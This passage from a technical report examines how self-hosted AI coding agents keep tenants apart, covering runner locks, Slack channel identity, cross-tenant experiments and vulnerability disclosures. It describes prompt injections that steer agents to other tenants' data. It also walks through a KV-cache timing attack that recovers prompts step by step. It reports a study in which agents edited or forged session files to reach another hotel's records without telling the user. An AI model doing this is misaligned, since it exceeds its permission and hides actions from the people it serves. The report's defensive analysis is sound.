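2. A runner with free capacity claims the session and locks to its owner. If a person started the session, the owner is that person's account.
3. The runner copies the repository from the code host and starts a Claude Code process.
4. While it has active sessions, the runner accepts more from the same owner, up to its capacity. The default capacity is one.
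5. When its active sessions have finished, the runner exits, by default immediately.
6. The operator's own software, such as Kubernetes, starts a new runner on an empty disk. It can serve any owner.

If A's session locks a runner with a capacity of four, B's session has to wait for another runner even though three places are free.

Replacing the disk is more reliable than cleaning it, because an agent can write to temporary folders and other places that a clean-up program doesn't cover. Anthropic offers an option that deletes each session's folders when the session ends, but it misses files elsewhere on the machine and may not run if something kills the runner.

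But the runner relies on the operator for step 6. Anthropic's sample configuration for Docker Compose, a tool that starts containers from a settings file, restarts the same container with its files intact. The restarted runner has no lock, so it can claim a session from B while A's transcripts are still on the disk. B's agent can then read them. Anthropic recommends this configuration only for evaluation. An operator who keeps it in production loses the separation between owners, even though every runner still locks as designed.

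### One session per container

The lock allows A's sessions to share a container, but Anthropic advises production operators to keep the capacity at one and destroy the container after each session.

Tenant A's sessions may not be equally safe. Suppose A asks one session to try out an unfamiliar open-source library and another to repair the payroll system. If the library's README contains an injected instruction, the first session's agent might follow it and read the payroll code, which it can access because both sessions run under the same operating-system account.

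Running the two sessions one after the other in the same container doesn't fully solve this. When a session ends, the runner sends no signal to background processes that have outlived the commands that started them, so one could still be running when the payroll session begins. Destroying the container ends any such process.

Giving each session its own container and memory limit also prevents one session's build from using so much memory that it ends another session. The runner itself doesn't divide memory between sessions.

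A stolen environment secret is a danger even with one session per container. Runners use this secret to register with Anthropic, and anyone who has it can register a runner and pick up any session in the environment's queue. In a fixed fleet, where the operator keeps a set number of runners going, the secret is on every runner's machine and any session's code can read it. An injected instruction in A's session could make the agent send the secret to an attacker, whose runner could then claim B's next session. The owner lock wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker's runner would lock to B.

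Anthropic recommends on-demand runners for this reason. A separate program, the orchestrator, holds the secret on a machine that never runs users' code. It starts a runner for each waiting session and gives the runner a single-use permit that can't register any other runner.

### Credentials that belong to one session

If the operator builds a credential into the runner's image, the template from which every container starts, A's and B's runners will both have the same key, even though each starts with an empty disk. Anthropic therefore advises operators to keep long-lived or broadly scoped credentials out of the image and issue new ones for each session. The wrapper script that exchanges a session's signed token for short-lived cloud credentials is one way to do this. The runner first downloads the repository before that script runs, so the operator needs a separate method for that download.

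According to Anthropic's *Verify session identity in self-hosted environments*, the token shows that Anthropic issued it for a particular session in a particular environment, and whether a user or an organisation's service key created that session. It doesn't show which process is presenting it. Any code that Claude runs can read and use the token.

A service that receives D's token should therefore not give the session all the access D has when logged in. If D is a database administrator but the session is fixing a web page, the credential the service issues should give access to the web page's repository but not the database. The credential should also expire no later than the token, which lasts four hours by default and eight at most. Anthropic publishes no list of revoked session tokens, so a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a stolen token until it expires.

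Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, documents a similar limit for the workers that run its agents on customers' machines. Each agent gets its own socket, a local connection point for requesting identity tokens. According to Cursor's *OIDC tokens*, any process under the worker's operating-system account can request tokens through that socket. If two agents run under that account, either could obtain tokens meant for the other. Per-session credentials work as intended only if the sessions' processes are also isolated from each other, which can be done by running each session in its own container.

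### When the owner is a Slack agent

Sessions that people start in a Slack channel through Claude Tag have no user account, so the Claude Tag agent owns them, no matter who sent the message. If three people each ask for something in one channel, a runner with a capacity of four can run all three sessions at the same time. It can also run them one after another if the operator has configured it to wait for more work before exiting.

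Anthropic's launch announcement, *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*, attributes the isolation between developers to separate checkouts, so each session works in its own copy of the code. The owner lock and the empty disk separate sessions from different accounts much more strongly than checkouts do. Channel sessions on one runner have little separation beyond their separate folders, which don't stop one session's agent from opening another session's files.

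Limiting each instance to one session at a time keeps sessions separate, but several people may still share a session. Anthropic defines each Slack thread as one persistent session that anyone in the channel can continue by replying. One user can therefore reply in another user's thread and ask about the code that the session has been reading. Locks and containers won't prevent this, because both users are in the same session.

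In Claude Tag, Claude acts in channels through its own service accounts, with the access that an administrator has given the channel. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains this choice with the example of three engineers and a product manager debugging a problem together, where no one person's permissions would always be the right ones. Agents also continue working after the person who asked has logged off. A member who can't open a repository can still ask Claude to read it if the channel has access. Anthropic suggests limiting a channel's access to what its least privileged member may see.

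The channel is in effect the tenant, which works well for the four colleagues in case 1. In case 2, the consultancy would need a private channel for each client, with only that client's developer in it.

Anthropic's documents differ on how many channels share an agent. In the post on agent identity, each private channel has its own identity, but all public channels in a workspace share one. The later *Identity token reference* states that an agent belongs to one channel. A runner locked to one agent could mix sessions from different public channels if they share that agent, but not if each channel has its own.

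By default, everyone in a Slack workspace can use Claude, according to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*. Administrators can limit use to members of the organisation or, on the Enterprise plan, to people with certain roles, but they can't set a separate list of permitted people for a single channel. Claude is off by default in channels with guests, and it never works in channels shared with another company. These rules would keep the staff of two competing clients from sharing a conversation with Claude, but they don't apply to two consultants at the same firm who each work for one of the clients.

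Other systems can't tell a channel's users apart, because the identity token that the channel's agent presents to them contains nothing about the person who made the request. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* treats this as an advantage, since the agent's abilities in a channel are predictable and its actions appear in audit logs under its own accounts. The company has announced plans to add a check that would also consider the requester's permissions.

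When a channel session runs on self-hosted runners (the customer's own machines), Claude can't yet use the credential sets that administrators attach to channels. The operator has to supply any credentials another way, and so has to decide what everyone in the channel may use.

Anthropic's documents differ on whether Claude can use personal credentials in shared channels. In its post on agent identity, Anthropic argued that a shared channel could never give others access to someone's private documents, because Claude used only service accounts there. According to Anthropic's glossary for Claude Tag, however, Claude can use a person's own connected tools in a channel for that person's tasks, with their permission. If someone allows this and Claude quotes one of their private documents in the thread, others in the channel can read it.

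### What the lock protects

The lock protects owners from each other, so its value depends on whether owners match the parties who need protection.

| Who counts as the owner | What stays apart | What can still mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user's account | A's files and B's files | A's work for two different clients |
| A channel's agent | Files from different channels | Work by everyone who can use Claude in the channel |
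| A client, as with an OpenClaw cell | Different clients' files | Work by everyone assigned to that client |

In case 2 each developer works for one client, so locking by account also separates the clients. If D takes on a second client, D's two projects can share a runner whenever its capacity is above one, even though the clients compete. Both projects use D's account, and the runner has no record of the clients. Running one session per container would keep the two projects' files apart without anyone having to register the second client with the runner.

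The lock also doesn't control who can get a runner. Any member of an organisation can dispatch a session to any of its environments, so B can always request a new runner with the same image and network access as A's. If the company's machines can query a payroll database without a password, B's agent can query it too, even from a clean disk. Creating a second environment for sensitive work doesn't help by itself, because Anthropic offers no access control for individual environments.

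An operator can lock a runner to A's account before it starts, so that it never runs B's sessions. Anthropic notes that a runner locked in advance also never picks up channel sessions, which have no account. If every runner on the sensitive network is locked to someone with permission to use that network, B can still queue a session, but none of those runners will pick it up.

### The cost of separate runners

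A fleet needs at least as many runners as it has owners active at the same time. With four active developers and two active channel agents as owners, it needs at least six runners. Anthropic suggests starting with 4 GiB of memory per session, so with one session per owner, this fleet would start with 24 GiB.

The comparison with pooling changes when owners run several sessions. Suppose each developer has two sessions and each channel agent has three, for a total of 14. The pooled rows below are hypothetical, because Anthropic's runners have no setting that turns off the owner lock.

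| Arrangement for 14 sessions | Containers | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One session per container | 14 | 14 × 4 = 56 GiB |
| Capacity of four, with the owner lock | 6 | 6 × 16 = 96 GiB |
| Capacity of four, owners pooled | 4 | 4 × 16 = 64 GiB |
| One large pool, sized for typical use | 1 | 31 GiB |

The safest arrangement needs less memory than either arrangement with a capacity of four, because it reserves none for unused session slots. With the owner lock and a capacity of four, the fleet has room for 24 sessions but runs 14, and no other owner can use the ten free slots.

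Pooling saves memory mainly when sessions need their maximum at different times. The last row uses invented figures: a session normally uses 1.5 GiB and reaches 4 GiB only during a build, and no more than four sessions build at once. The pool then needs 10 × 1.5 + 4 × 4 = 31 GiB, a saving of 25 GiB. If a fifth session starts a build, the total rises to 33.5 GiB and the kernel may end another tenant's session. An operator would have to measure real builds to know how much pooling would save.

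Idle sessions can take up more capacity than active ones. By default, a session keeps its slot after Claude finishes responding, and its runner stays locked. If 20 developers each leave a finished session open, they occupy 20 runners and 80 GiB, even if only four of them are working. The operator can release sessions after a period without activity, for example 30 minutes.

A released session resumes from a new copy of the repository and loses any work it hadn't pushed to the code host. Anthropic offers an option to push the session's commits to a branch before the release, but the next runner fetches that branch without verifying who pushed to it. Anyone allowed to change the branch could put code into A's resumed session, so Anthropic tells operators to restrict who can push to these branches.

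OpenClaw has a cell for each tenant even when the tenant is inactive, so it can use more memory than a design that gives each session a runner. If five of 100 customers were working, with one session each, the per-session design would need five runners and 20 GiB. A hundred running cells could use up to 200 GB under Fleet's default limits, although idle ones may need much less. The operator can stop idle cells, but a stopped cell can't answer messages.

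Separate instances also take more work to maintain. OpenClaw provides commands that upgrade or back up one cell at a time, and Fleet manages cells only on a single host. Anthropic's customers have to build the runner image, operate the fleet and control its network. Anthropic considers its hosted service the better choice for most teams.

The colleagues in case 1 need at least four runners when all of them are active, because a team can't own sessions that its members start from their own accounts. The bigger drawback is the loss of shared context. Any notes the agent leaves on A's disk disappear when the runner exits, so B's agent has to work out the same things again. The effect on memory is smaller, since four sessions would need about 16 GiB on one machine too.

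## Experiments on keeping tenants apart

Researchers have tested how often one tenant's data leaks to another through agents' data-fetching tools, shared search indexes and the caches of model services. Few of these experiments involved programming, so how far their results apply to coding agents depends on what else the agent can access.

### When the model chooses the tenant

Many services that hold several customers' data require the calling program to name the customer. A hotel-management service might offer a tool called `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)`. The service checks that the logged-in user is allowed to see that hotel's data, then returns its bookings. This works for ordinary programs because their code determines which hotel they name. To change the hotel, an attacker would have to alter the code or steal a login.

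A language model fills in `hotel_id` using everything it has read, which may include a stranger's email. If the user manages three hotels, injected text can redirect the agent from one to another, and the permission check still passes because the user has access to all three. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a confused deputy whose choices can vary from run to run. One successful injection can then expose everything the user is allowed to see, not only data for the hotel they are working on.

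They tested this on a commercial hotel-management system run by the company where three of them work. Each agent acted for a user who was entitled to access three hotels but was working on one. In one version of the tool, the agent supplied `hotel_id` and the server checked it against the user's rights. Another version had no `hotel_id`, and the session determined the hotel. The last version restored `hotel_id` and added a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data.

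Some of the requests were harmless. Others gave a plausible business reason for wanting another hotel's figures, imitated a command from a system authority, or hid an instruction in a guest's note. The researchers counted a leak whenever the server's log showed that a tool had returned another hotel's records, whatever the agent reported. They ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. Most agents reached the tools through a command line or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

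The table shows how many trials leaked when the user gave a plausible business reason.

| Models | Agent supplies `hotel_id` | No `hotel_id` in the tool | `hotel_id` plus standing instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 1 of 13 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 11 of 13 | Not tested |
| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Not tested |
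| Three GPT-5.6 models | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 26 of 41 | 12 of 56 | 0 of 33 |

When the agents supplied `hotel_id`, they asked for the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server returned it all 26 times. The set-up guaranteed that the server would return it, because a user with rights to all three hotels always passes the check. The more informative result is how readily most of the agents asked. Several noted that the request might not be authorised but supplied the figures anyway.

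Whether those 26 answers were breaches depends on who the tenants are. If one owner owns all three hotels and wants to compare them, the agent did its job. If a management company runs the hotels for competing owners, the agent disclosed one owner's figures while working for another.

Claude leaked in every trial without the standing instruction and in none with it. The GPT-5.6 models didn't leak even without the instruction, so their results don't show whether it helps.

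Resistance to the two cruder attacks also varied by model. With `hotel_id` in the tool, GPT-5.4 mini obeyed all 18 fake system commands but none of the 18 hidden notes. Gemini obeyed all 18 commands and half of the notes. Claude and the GPT-5.6 models resisted all 56 attempts. An operator who switches models could therefore change the leak rate without changing any of its own code.

### Fixing the tenant below the agent

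Baig and colleagues recommend removing the tenant identifier from the tool, so that an agent has no field in which to request hotel 18. In their design, the server reads the user's permitted hotels from a signed login token, and a layer below the tool adds the corresponding filter to every database query.

The filter has to cover every table that a query uses. In the company's database, one link between tables joined records from different hotels in 15.72% of rows. A query could correctly select one hotel's bookings and still return a guest's name and telephone number from another hotel's records.

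In the trials without `hotel_id`, the tool never accepted a call that named another hotel. The 12 leaks in that column of the table came from agents that used their shell to switch the session to another hotel. The test software stored the session's hotel in an ordinary text file. Seven agents edited the file and five wrote a new one elsewhere, and none of them told the user. The study's first detector looked for session files in unexpected places, so it missed the seven agents that had edited the original.

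The company's real system uses a signed token, which an agent can't alter without invalidating the signature. Its server rejected all seven kinds of missing, altered or invalid credential that the researchers tried. They didn't run an end-to-end test of whether it accepts a valid token.

A signature doesn't prevent one agent from using another's token. Some agents in the experiment used a session file from a neighbouring trial, and the log then attributed their actions to that trial. An operator must therefore also keep each tenant's signed token where other tenants' agents can't read it.

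Baig and colleagues initially suspected that access to a shell determined whether an agent would forge its permissions. They tested Claude with the same tools and prompts, with and without a shell and file access, and found no leaks in 15 trials under each condition. A shell makes such forgery possible, but not every model attempts it. Fifteen trials are too few to rule out a substantial leak rate, since the 95% confidence interval extends to 20%.

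The trials give only limited evidence that removing `hotel_id` stops injected commands. The fake commands and hidden notes produced no leaks in 108 trials with the other two versions of the tool, but all of those trials used Claude or GPT-5.6, which had also resisted the attacks when they could choose the hotel. No trials tested these attacks against the restricted tool with Gemini or GPT-5.4 mini. The stronger argument for the design is that the tool can't express the injected request.

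The deployed design also isolates data less strictly than the experiment might suggest, because it confines an agent to the hotels its user may see, which may include more than the one the session is for. An injected instruction could still move a manager's agent between the manager's own hotels unless the session's credential covers only one of them. In the consultancy example, if developer D works for two competing clients, D would need a separate credential for each to keep their data apart.

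### Slow queries and missing indexes

Filtering by a user's whole list of hotels can be slow. An index lets a database find matching rows without reading the entire table, but some ways of checking a hotel against a list prevent the database from using it efficiently. In a test with three hotels, one such query took 5,781 milliseconds. Rewriting it so that the database looked up each hotel separately reduced this to 101 milliseconds. The rewrite helped only on tables with an index on the hotel column, and about a fifth of the tables had no such index.

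The company hasn't deployed the rewritten query. Its production system adds the filter in application code, because changing the production database requires special approval. With three hotels, a typical query took 452 milliseconds, compared with 65 for a simple filter. Of the 387 extra milliseconds, 346 came from a condition that excludes deleted records and has no suitable index, so most of the delay was due to an untuned database rather than to isolation.

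Queries slowed sharply for users with many hotels, from about 1.1 seconds for 10 hotels to 10 seconds for 15, because the database switched to a different search strategy. Enforcing the filter inside the database avoided this jump and took about 1.5 seconds for 20 hotels. It is also safer, because code that bypasses the application's filter can read every tenant's rows, whereas the database would reject the query.

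The production system also opens a new database connection for each request, so that one user's permissions can't remain on a connection that another user receives. This added 638 milliseconds, about 21 times the duration of a typical simple query. The measurement included a private network link, so the delay would probably be shorter on a server beside the database. Reusing connections and resetting their permissions would be faster, but an incorrect reset could silently expose another tenant's data.

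### Relevant documents that belong to someone else

An agent can also retrieve another tenant's data without naming a tenant. Many agents search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the model's prompt. A search engine ranks documents by how well they match the question, regardless of who is allowed to read them. If A asks how to handle failed logins, the best match may be a design note from B's client.

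Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the gap between relevance and authorisation. They require a document to pass two tests before the model sees it:

relevance(query, document) > threshold, and permission(user, document) = permit

The permission test was implemented in OGX, an open-source server for running agents. The server attaches an owner to each document when the document arrives. Before returning a document, the server compares the user's attributes, such as team and role, with the document's.

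The experiment used 300 synthetic documents, 100 each for a finance, an engineering and a legal tenant. It compared searches with and without the permission test, and agents whose tool calls the user's program managed with agents whose tool calls the server managed. Each of the four combinations was tested with 300 ordinary questions, 300 questions about another tenant's material and 90 prompt injections.

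| Where the agent's loop runs | Permission test | Cross-tenant questions that leaked | Injections that leaked | Median response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's program | No | 98–100% | 72 of 90 | 3.6 seconds |
| User's program | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 | 3.4 seconds |
| Server | No | 98–100% | 56 of 90 | 7.5 seconds |
| Server | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 | 6.4 seconds |

The leakage test compared a permission check with no access control at all, so a large difference was almost inevitable. The zeros are useful mainly for confirming that the software applies its rule correctly, including when the prompt contains an attack. A comparison with a separate server for each tenant would have been more demanding, but the test didn't include one, although *OGX* (2026) lists that as one of three supported arrangements.

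The permission test added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Contacting the login server took about 14 milliseconds, finding the tenant's document store took about 5, and evaluating the rule took less than 1. The model took much longer, at several seconds. Running the agent's loop on the server added about 3 seconds, but the researchers timed complete responses, and streaming would let users see the first words sooner.

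Both versions with the permission test leaked nothing, so the table shows no security benefit in return for those 3 seconds. Arceo and Narsing justify them by arguing that a malicious or compromised program could skip the protected search and call an unprotected one. Their argument is sound if users control the program that runs the loop, but an operator that already runs the whole harness on its own server gains less from the change.

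Some databases can check permissions only after the search, which makes the results less useful in large collections. If 24 of 25 matches belong to other tenants, for example, the user gets only one. In the researchers' test, the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top five results fell from 100% with 100 text passages to 0.2% with 50,000. Nothing leaked, but the agent would have missed almost all the relevant documents. Databases that filter by tenant during the search avoid this problem.

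### How a shared cache reveals text

Arceo and Narsing let all tenants share one model and excluded attacks based on timing or caches from their study. Such attacks can reveal a prompt even if every document search is secure.

Before a model produces any output, it processes the prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes numbers that depend on that token and everything before it. A model service can save these numbers and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how the software finds a match. It divides the prompt into blocks and computes a fingerprint for each one:

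h₀ = H(block 0), and hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j)

H is a function that turns text into a short, practically unique value. The formula contains nothing about the tenant, so two tenants who send the same opening text get the same fingerprints and share the saved work. The second tenant's answer arrives sooner, which reveals that someone has recently sent that text.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, used this kind of sharing to recover whole prompts. Their attack works one token at a time:

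1. The attacker already knows how a prompt begins, for example "Imagine you are". A model on the attacker's own computer suggests likely next tokens.
2. The attacker sends a request for each suggestion, with batches of dummy requests before and after them.
3. The server gives priority to requests that match the most saved text. A correct guess therefore returns between the two dummy batches, while wrong guesses return after both.
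4. The attacker adds the correct token to the known text and repeats the process.

The researchers attacked SGLang, a model-serving program, running Llama 2 13B on one graphics processor. They report success rates of 95% without prior knowledge, 98% when the attacker knew the user's input and wanted the surrounding template, and 99% when the attacker knew the template and wanted the input. These figures include partial recoveries. Without prior knowledge, the attack fully recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts, but only 56 of the 180 that came from fill-in-the-blank templates.

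Recovering a whole prompt without prior knowledge took an average of 1,502 to 4,843 guesses, depending on the type of prompt and not counting the dummy requests. Prior knowledge could greatly reduce the number of requests. In one case, an attacker who knew the template needed 60 requests to recover a person's gender, age, weight and height. Wu and colleagues ran all their tests on a local server. In a public cloud, the attacker's request may go to a different processor from the victim's, where the victim's prompt isn't cached.

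### Cache boundaries since 2025

*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that commercial services now limit each cache to one organisation, workspace or account. Operators who run models themselves with vLLM, another serving program, can add a salt to each request. This extra value enters the first fingerprint, so only requests with the same salt can match. Either measure prevents an attacker outside the boundary from using the cache to test guesses.

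With private caches, the server has to process the same text again for each user whose prompt contains it. *CachePrune* (2026) reports that turning off sharing between users removes most of the cache's efficiency gains, and proposes sharing only the parts of a prompt that aren't sensitive. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) takes a similar approach and reports up to 2.66 times the throughput of isolated caches.

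Sun and Xiao give a strong reason to doubt such compromises. Anything still shared can be detected, and hiding the speed of the matching request isn't enough, because the requests queued behind it also finish sooner. Their attacker sends a guess in the middle of a burst of its own short requests and counts how many processing steps those requests take. If the guess was in the cache, the short requests finish earlier.

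On one vLLM server running at up to half its capacity, an attacker could detect with a single guess whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache. The probability of answering "cached" was at least 0.98 higher when the text was there than when it wasn't. To reduce this difference to 0.1 on an otherwise idle server, random delays had to average 9 to 16 times the time saved by the cache. The attack confirms a guess about a whole text, which is easier than recovering an unknown one.

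Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust each other, supplied by whichever part of the system can identify the groups. Separating caches by account is often not enough. In the website-builder example, all 200 customers' prompts reach the model service through the builder's one account, so the customers still share a cache limited to that account.

Real installations use the same arrangement. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) describes a workshop in which each participant ran Claude Code in a separate workspace on a shared server, but all used one credential for the model service. Sharing a credential is reasonable for people following the same tutorial, but competing clients would need separate accounts or another boundary that the model service recognises.

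### A coding-agent cluster inside one company

Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, describe a cluster at the electronics manufacturer Pegatron that serves models to coding agents. They followed one developer for two 28-day periods, first with Claude Code and Anthropic's hosted models, then with the open-source agent Opencode and models on the company's own shared cluster. They measured token use, spending and code changes to study cost, code quality and the developer's workload. They did not measure leakage between departments, so the study is evidence of how a company designed its isolation, but not of whether the isolation works.

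The company recognises that the cluster's memory holds code and prompts from several departments. It separates them with hardware partitions, network rules, encrypted connections and access tokens for individual developers. However, the hardware partitions don't cover the machines that serve the large model, and the cache was on. Access tokens control who may send a request, but two departments with valid tokens could still match each other's saved text if their requests reached the same cache. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that requests may reuse saved text and rely on the other layers for isolation. A salt for each department would address the timing attack, which those layers don't.

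Salting would probably remove less of the benefit of caching for a coding agent than for a chatbot. A coding agent sends its growing conversation back to the model at every step, so it mostly reuses its own earlier text. With the hosted models, the developer's requests averaged about 480,000 prompt tokens, and 99.3% of all prompt tokens came from the cache. A private cache would keep nearly all of that saving and lose only the reuse of text that different users share, such as the harness's standard instructions. This is an inference from one developer's work, and colleagues on the same repository might share more text.

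### File paths as tenant identifiers

On the four developers' server, a file path plays the same role as `hotel_id`. The model chooses the path, and the operating system allows the access because one account owns every folder. Removing the identifier from a tool corresponds to giving B's agent a filesystem that doesn't contain A's folder, which a separate container can provide.

The hotel experiment is the most relevant of these studies to coding agents, because most of its trials used agent software with a shell, including OpenAI's Codex. Its tasks involved hotel records, so its leak rates don't predict how often a coding agent would open another client's repository. But coding agents could evade a restricted tool the same way the agents in the experiment did, because they normally have permission to edit files and run commands. If a coding agent's credentials or session settings are in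 a file it can write to, it can change them during ordinary work.

A permission check on document search gives less protection in a coding agent. If two clients' documents share one index, the check can keep client B's design notes out of client A's search results. But coding agents also run text-matching commands directly on the files, and those commands bypass the index and its permission check. The operator would also have to separate the clients' working folders.

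The cache attacks don't depend on the agent's tools, but the structure of a coding agent's prompt affects how much they can reveal. A cache match must begin at the first token, so an attacker testing for a particular source file has to reproduce everything that came before it in the conversation. This is difficult late in a long session, when the preceding text includes the user's questions and command output. It is easier near the start, where the harness's standard instructions may be public and a project's `CLAUDE.md` file may follow a predictable pattern.

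## Vulnerability reports that turn on who shares the machine

Security researchers have also found leaks between users in products that people were already running. When developers decide whether such a report describes a vulnerability, the answer can depend on whether they expect people who distrust each other to share the software. Some of the flaws matter mainly to such users, while others could also harm someone working alone. Developers reject some reports for relying on a kind of sharing that the product doesn't support.

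### Machine-wide settings on Windows

The AI coding tools Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all had the same flaw on Windows in early 2026. Each looks in a folder meant for administrators for settings that apply to everyone on the computer, but Windows lets ordinary users create folders in that location. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) found in *CVE-2026-35603* that none of the tools reserved its folder for administrators at installation or checked who had written the settings before loading them.

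The settings can include hooks or similar commands that run automatically. One user could therefore run commands under another user's account, even an administrator's, and reach that person's source code and credentials. The victim would see no prompt or warning. In Codex, the same file could also switch off the sandbox and the approval prompts. The model plays no part in this, so even a model that always resisted prompt injection would not prevent the attack.

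Suppose the operator in case 2 moves the four developers to a shared Windows machine and gives each one a separate account, private folders and their own copy of the agent. This is much better than one account for everyone, but the flaw would still have let A run commands as B and take the code of B's client. In case 1, A would gain less because the colleagues may already read each other's work, but A could still get administrator rights if a colleague had them.

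MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record of the Claude Code flaw, rates it medium, at 5.4 out of 10, and states that an attack would have required a shared Windows system with several users. "Users" here has to mean accounts, not people. A careful programmer might have an everyday account and a separate administrator account on a computer that nobody else uses. Malware in the everyday account could have used the flaw to take over the administrator account if the programmer ever started Claude Code in the administrator account.

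The four developers responded differently. The table gives the position when Kalendarov and colleagues published their findings in June.

| Tool | Date of report | Response by June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 5 January | Anthropic moved the settings to a folder that only administrators can change |
| Cursor | 12 January | No formal reply |
| Codex | 16 February | The bug bounty programme reproduced the flaw, then marked the report unresolved |
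| Gemini CLI | Not published | Google promised a "documentation update" |

Version 2.1.75 of Claude Code contains Anthropic's fix. Companies that legitimately kept settings in the old folder had to move them, so Anthropic emailed the affected customers before making the change.

Anthropic and Google both expect administrators to control the machine-wide settings. Anthropic changed its software so that they do by default, while Google leaves this to the customer. *Gemini CLI for the enterprise*, Google's guide, tells administrators to manage the settings file and protect it with suitable permissions. This advice works for administrators who use the feature. Those who have never used it have no file to protect and little reason to read the page, but an ordinary user on their machine can create the missing folder before they do. Anthropic's change therefore helps most where operators have never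 considered the problem.

Neither Cursor nor OpenAI is known to have given a reason that involves tenancy, but both have fixed comparable flaws that endanger a single user. Before version 3.0.0, Cursor could run hooks from a project's own files without asking the user, according to *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes a flaw in how Codex handled configuration files. Before OpenAI fixed it, an attacker could use it to run code on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious folder.

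This pattern would be expected if companies assume that each computer has one user, but a slow or overloaded security team could also produce it. Developers also turn down reports that have nothing to do with sharing. When a user first runs Codex in a folder, a dialog asks whether to continue, and agreeing loads the project's configuration, which can run code immediately. PromptArmor's *OpenAI Codex PSA on Malicious Config Files* argues that the dialog is misleading because it warns about prompt injection rather than this risk. The response to PromptArmor's report was that the user was "already accepting the risk".

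### One customer's code on CodeRabbit's server

CodeRabbit is a hosted service that reviews proposed code changes for many customers. It reads each change with a language model and also runs dozens of ordinary code-checking programs on the customer's files. Those programs can sometimes execute code from the project they are checking, so CodeRabbit normally runs them in a sandbox, but in January 2025 one of them, RuboCop, was running outside it.

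*How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes using this gap to run code on the company's production server from a free trial account. The program's environment held passwords and keys for the whole service, including the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app. With that key, Amiet could create access tokens for any of the more than 80,000 accounts that had installed the app. Most customers had nothing to do with the malicious change and no way to prevent it.

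Amiet puts the number of exposed repositories at 1 million. That figure comes from CodeRabbit's website and probably includes repositories on other code hosts, so the GitHub key likely gave access to fewer. The key allowed both reading and writing, so an attacker could have replaced a customer's published software with malware and harmed people who don't use CodeRabbit themselves.

CodeRabbit rightly expected hostile code from the customers sharing its servers and had built a sandbox for it, but it didn't run every program inside the sandbox. Its AI reviewer posted a comment on Amiet's change warning of a critical security risk, but the server was already executing the test code in that change.

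The company accepted the report and called the error an oversight. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it confirmed the flaw and disabled RuboCop within an hour, replaced the exposed credentials within three, and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within twelve. It then added automatic checks that stop any service from being deployed outside the sandbox. Amiet recommends going further by giving such programs no environment variables and blocking their network access wherever possible.

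This flaw would also have mattered to a company running the same software only for itself. Many open-source projects accept proposed changes from strangers, and a stranger's change could have stolen that company's keys. Sharing raised the potential loss from one customer's repositories to every customer's. The choice of credential also raised it, because if the environment had contained only a short-lived token for the repository under review, the flaw would have exposed little beyond that repository.

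Qodo, another code-review service, had the same weakness as CodeRabbit. In *How We Exploited Qodo*, Amiet (2026) reports running code on the production server behind Qodo's GitHub app, which could have given an attacker write access to customers' repositories. Amiet also obtained a key with administrator rights over Qodo's cloud account. Qodo says in *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* that it has fixed the flaw and found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

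### The OpenClaw reports that count

OpenClaw's policy excludes gateways shared by users who distrust each other, but the project still publishes advisories about shared gateways. In March 2026 it disclosed a flaw affecting Slack workspaces where the operator had limited who could use the agent. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25527 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), OpenClaw accepted some button clicks and form submissions before it had fully checked the sender, so a workspace member who wasn't allowed to use the agent could add text to an active session. OpenClaw fixed the flaw and noted in the same advisory that it doesn't support isolation between hostile users of one gateway.

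The advisory and the note are consistent. OpenClaw promises to keep out people without permission, and the flaw let them in. The flaw could harm an agent's only permitted user as easily as a team, because that user may share a workspace with hundreds of people.

GitLab's April advisory *GHSA-5h3f-885m-v22w* (2026) records that changing the shared token callers use to connect to a gateway didn't disconnect anyone already connected with the old one. If D had left the team for a rival and the operator had then changed the token, D's open connection would have kept working. Similarly, a lone user who changed a stolen token would not have disconnected the thief. OpenClaw states that the advisory "does not assume a multi-tenant service boundary". It didn't need to, because both D and the thief were outside the single boundary once the token changed.

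Two other flaws bypassed an operator's limits on which sessions an agent may see. NVD's *CVE-2026-41350 Detail* describes a status tool that didn't enforce those limits when the agent ran outside a sandbox. OSV's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.29* (2026) describes a shared-memory search that skipped the visibility check and could return entries the session shouldn't have seen. The security firm VulnCheck assigned that record, so the classification is the firm's and not necessarily OpenClaw's.

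| Behaviour | Who could be harmed | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An unpermitted Slack member adds text to a session | Any user, even a sole one | Fixed in 2026.2.25 |
| Old connections survive a change of token | Any user, even a sole one | OpenClaw advisory, April 2026 |
| The status tool ignores the operator's limit on sessions | Users from whom the operator meant to withhold something | Affects versions before 2026.3.31 |
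| Memory search skips the visibility check | Users from whom the operator meant to withhold something | Affects versions before 2026.4.29 |
| By default, B's agent can read A's transcript | Users who distrust each other | OpenClaw closes such reports without action |

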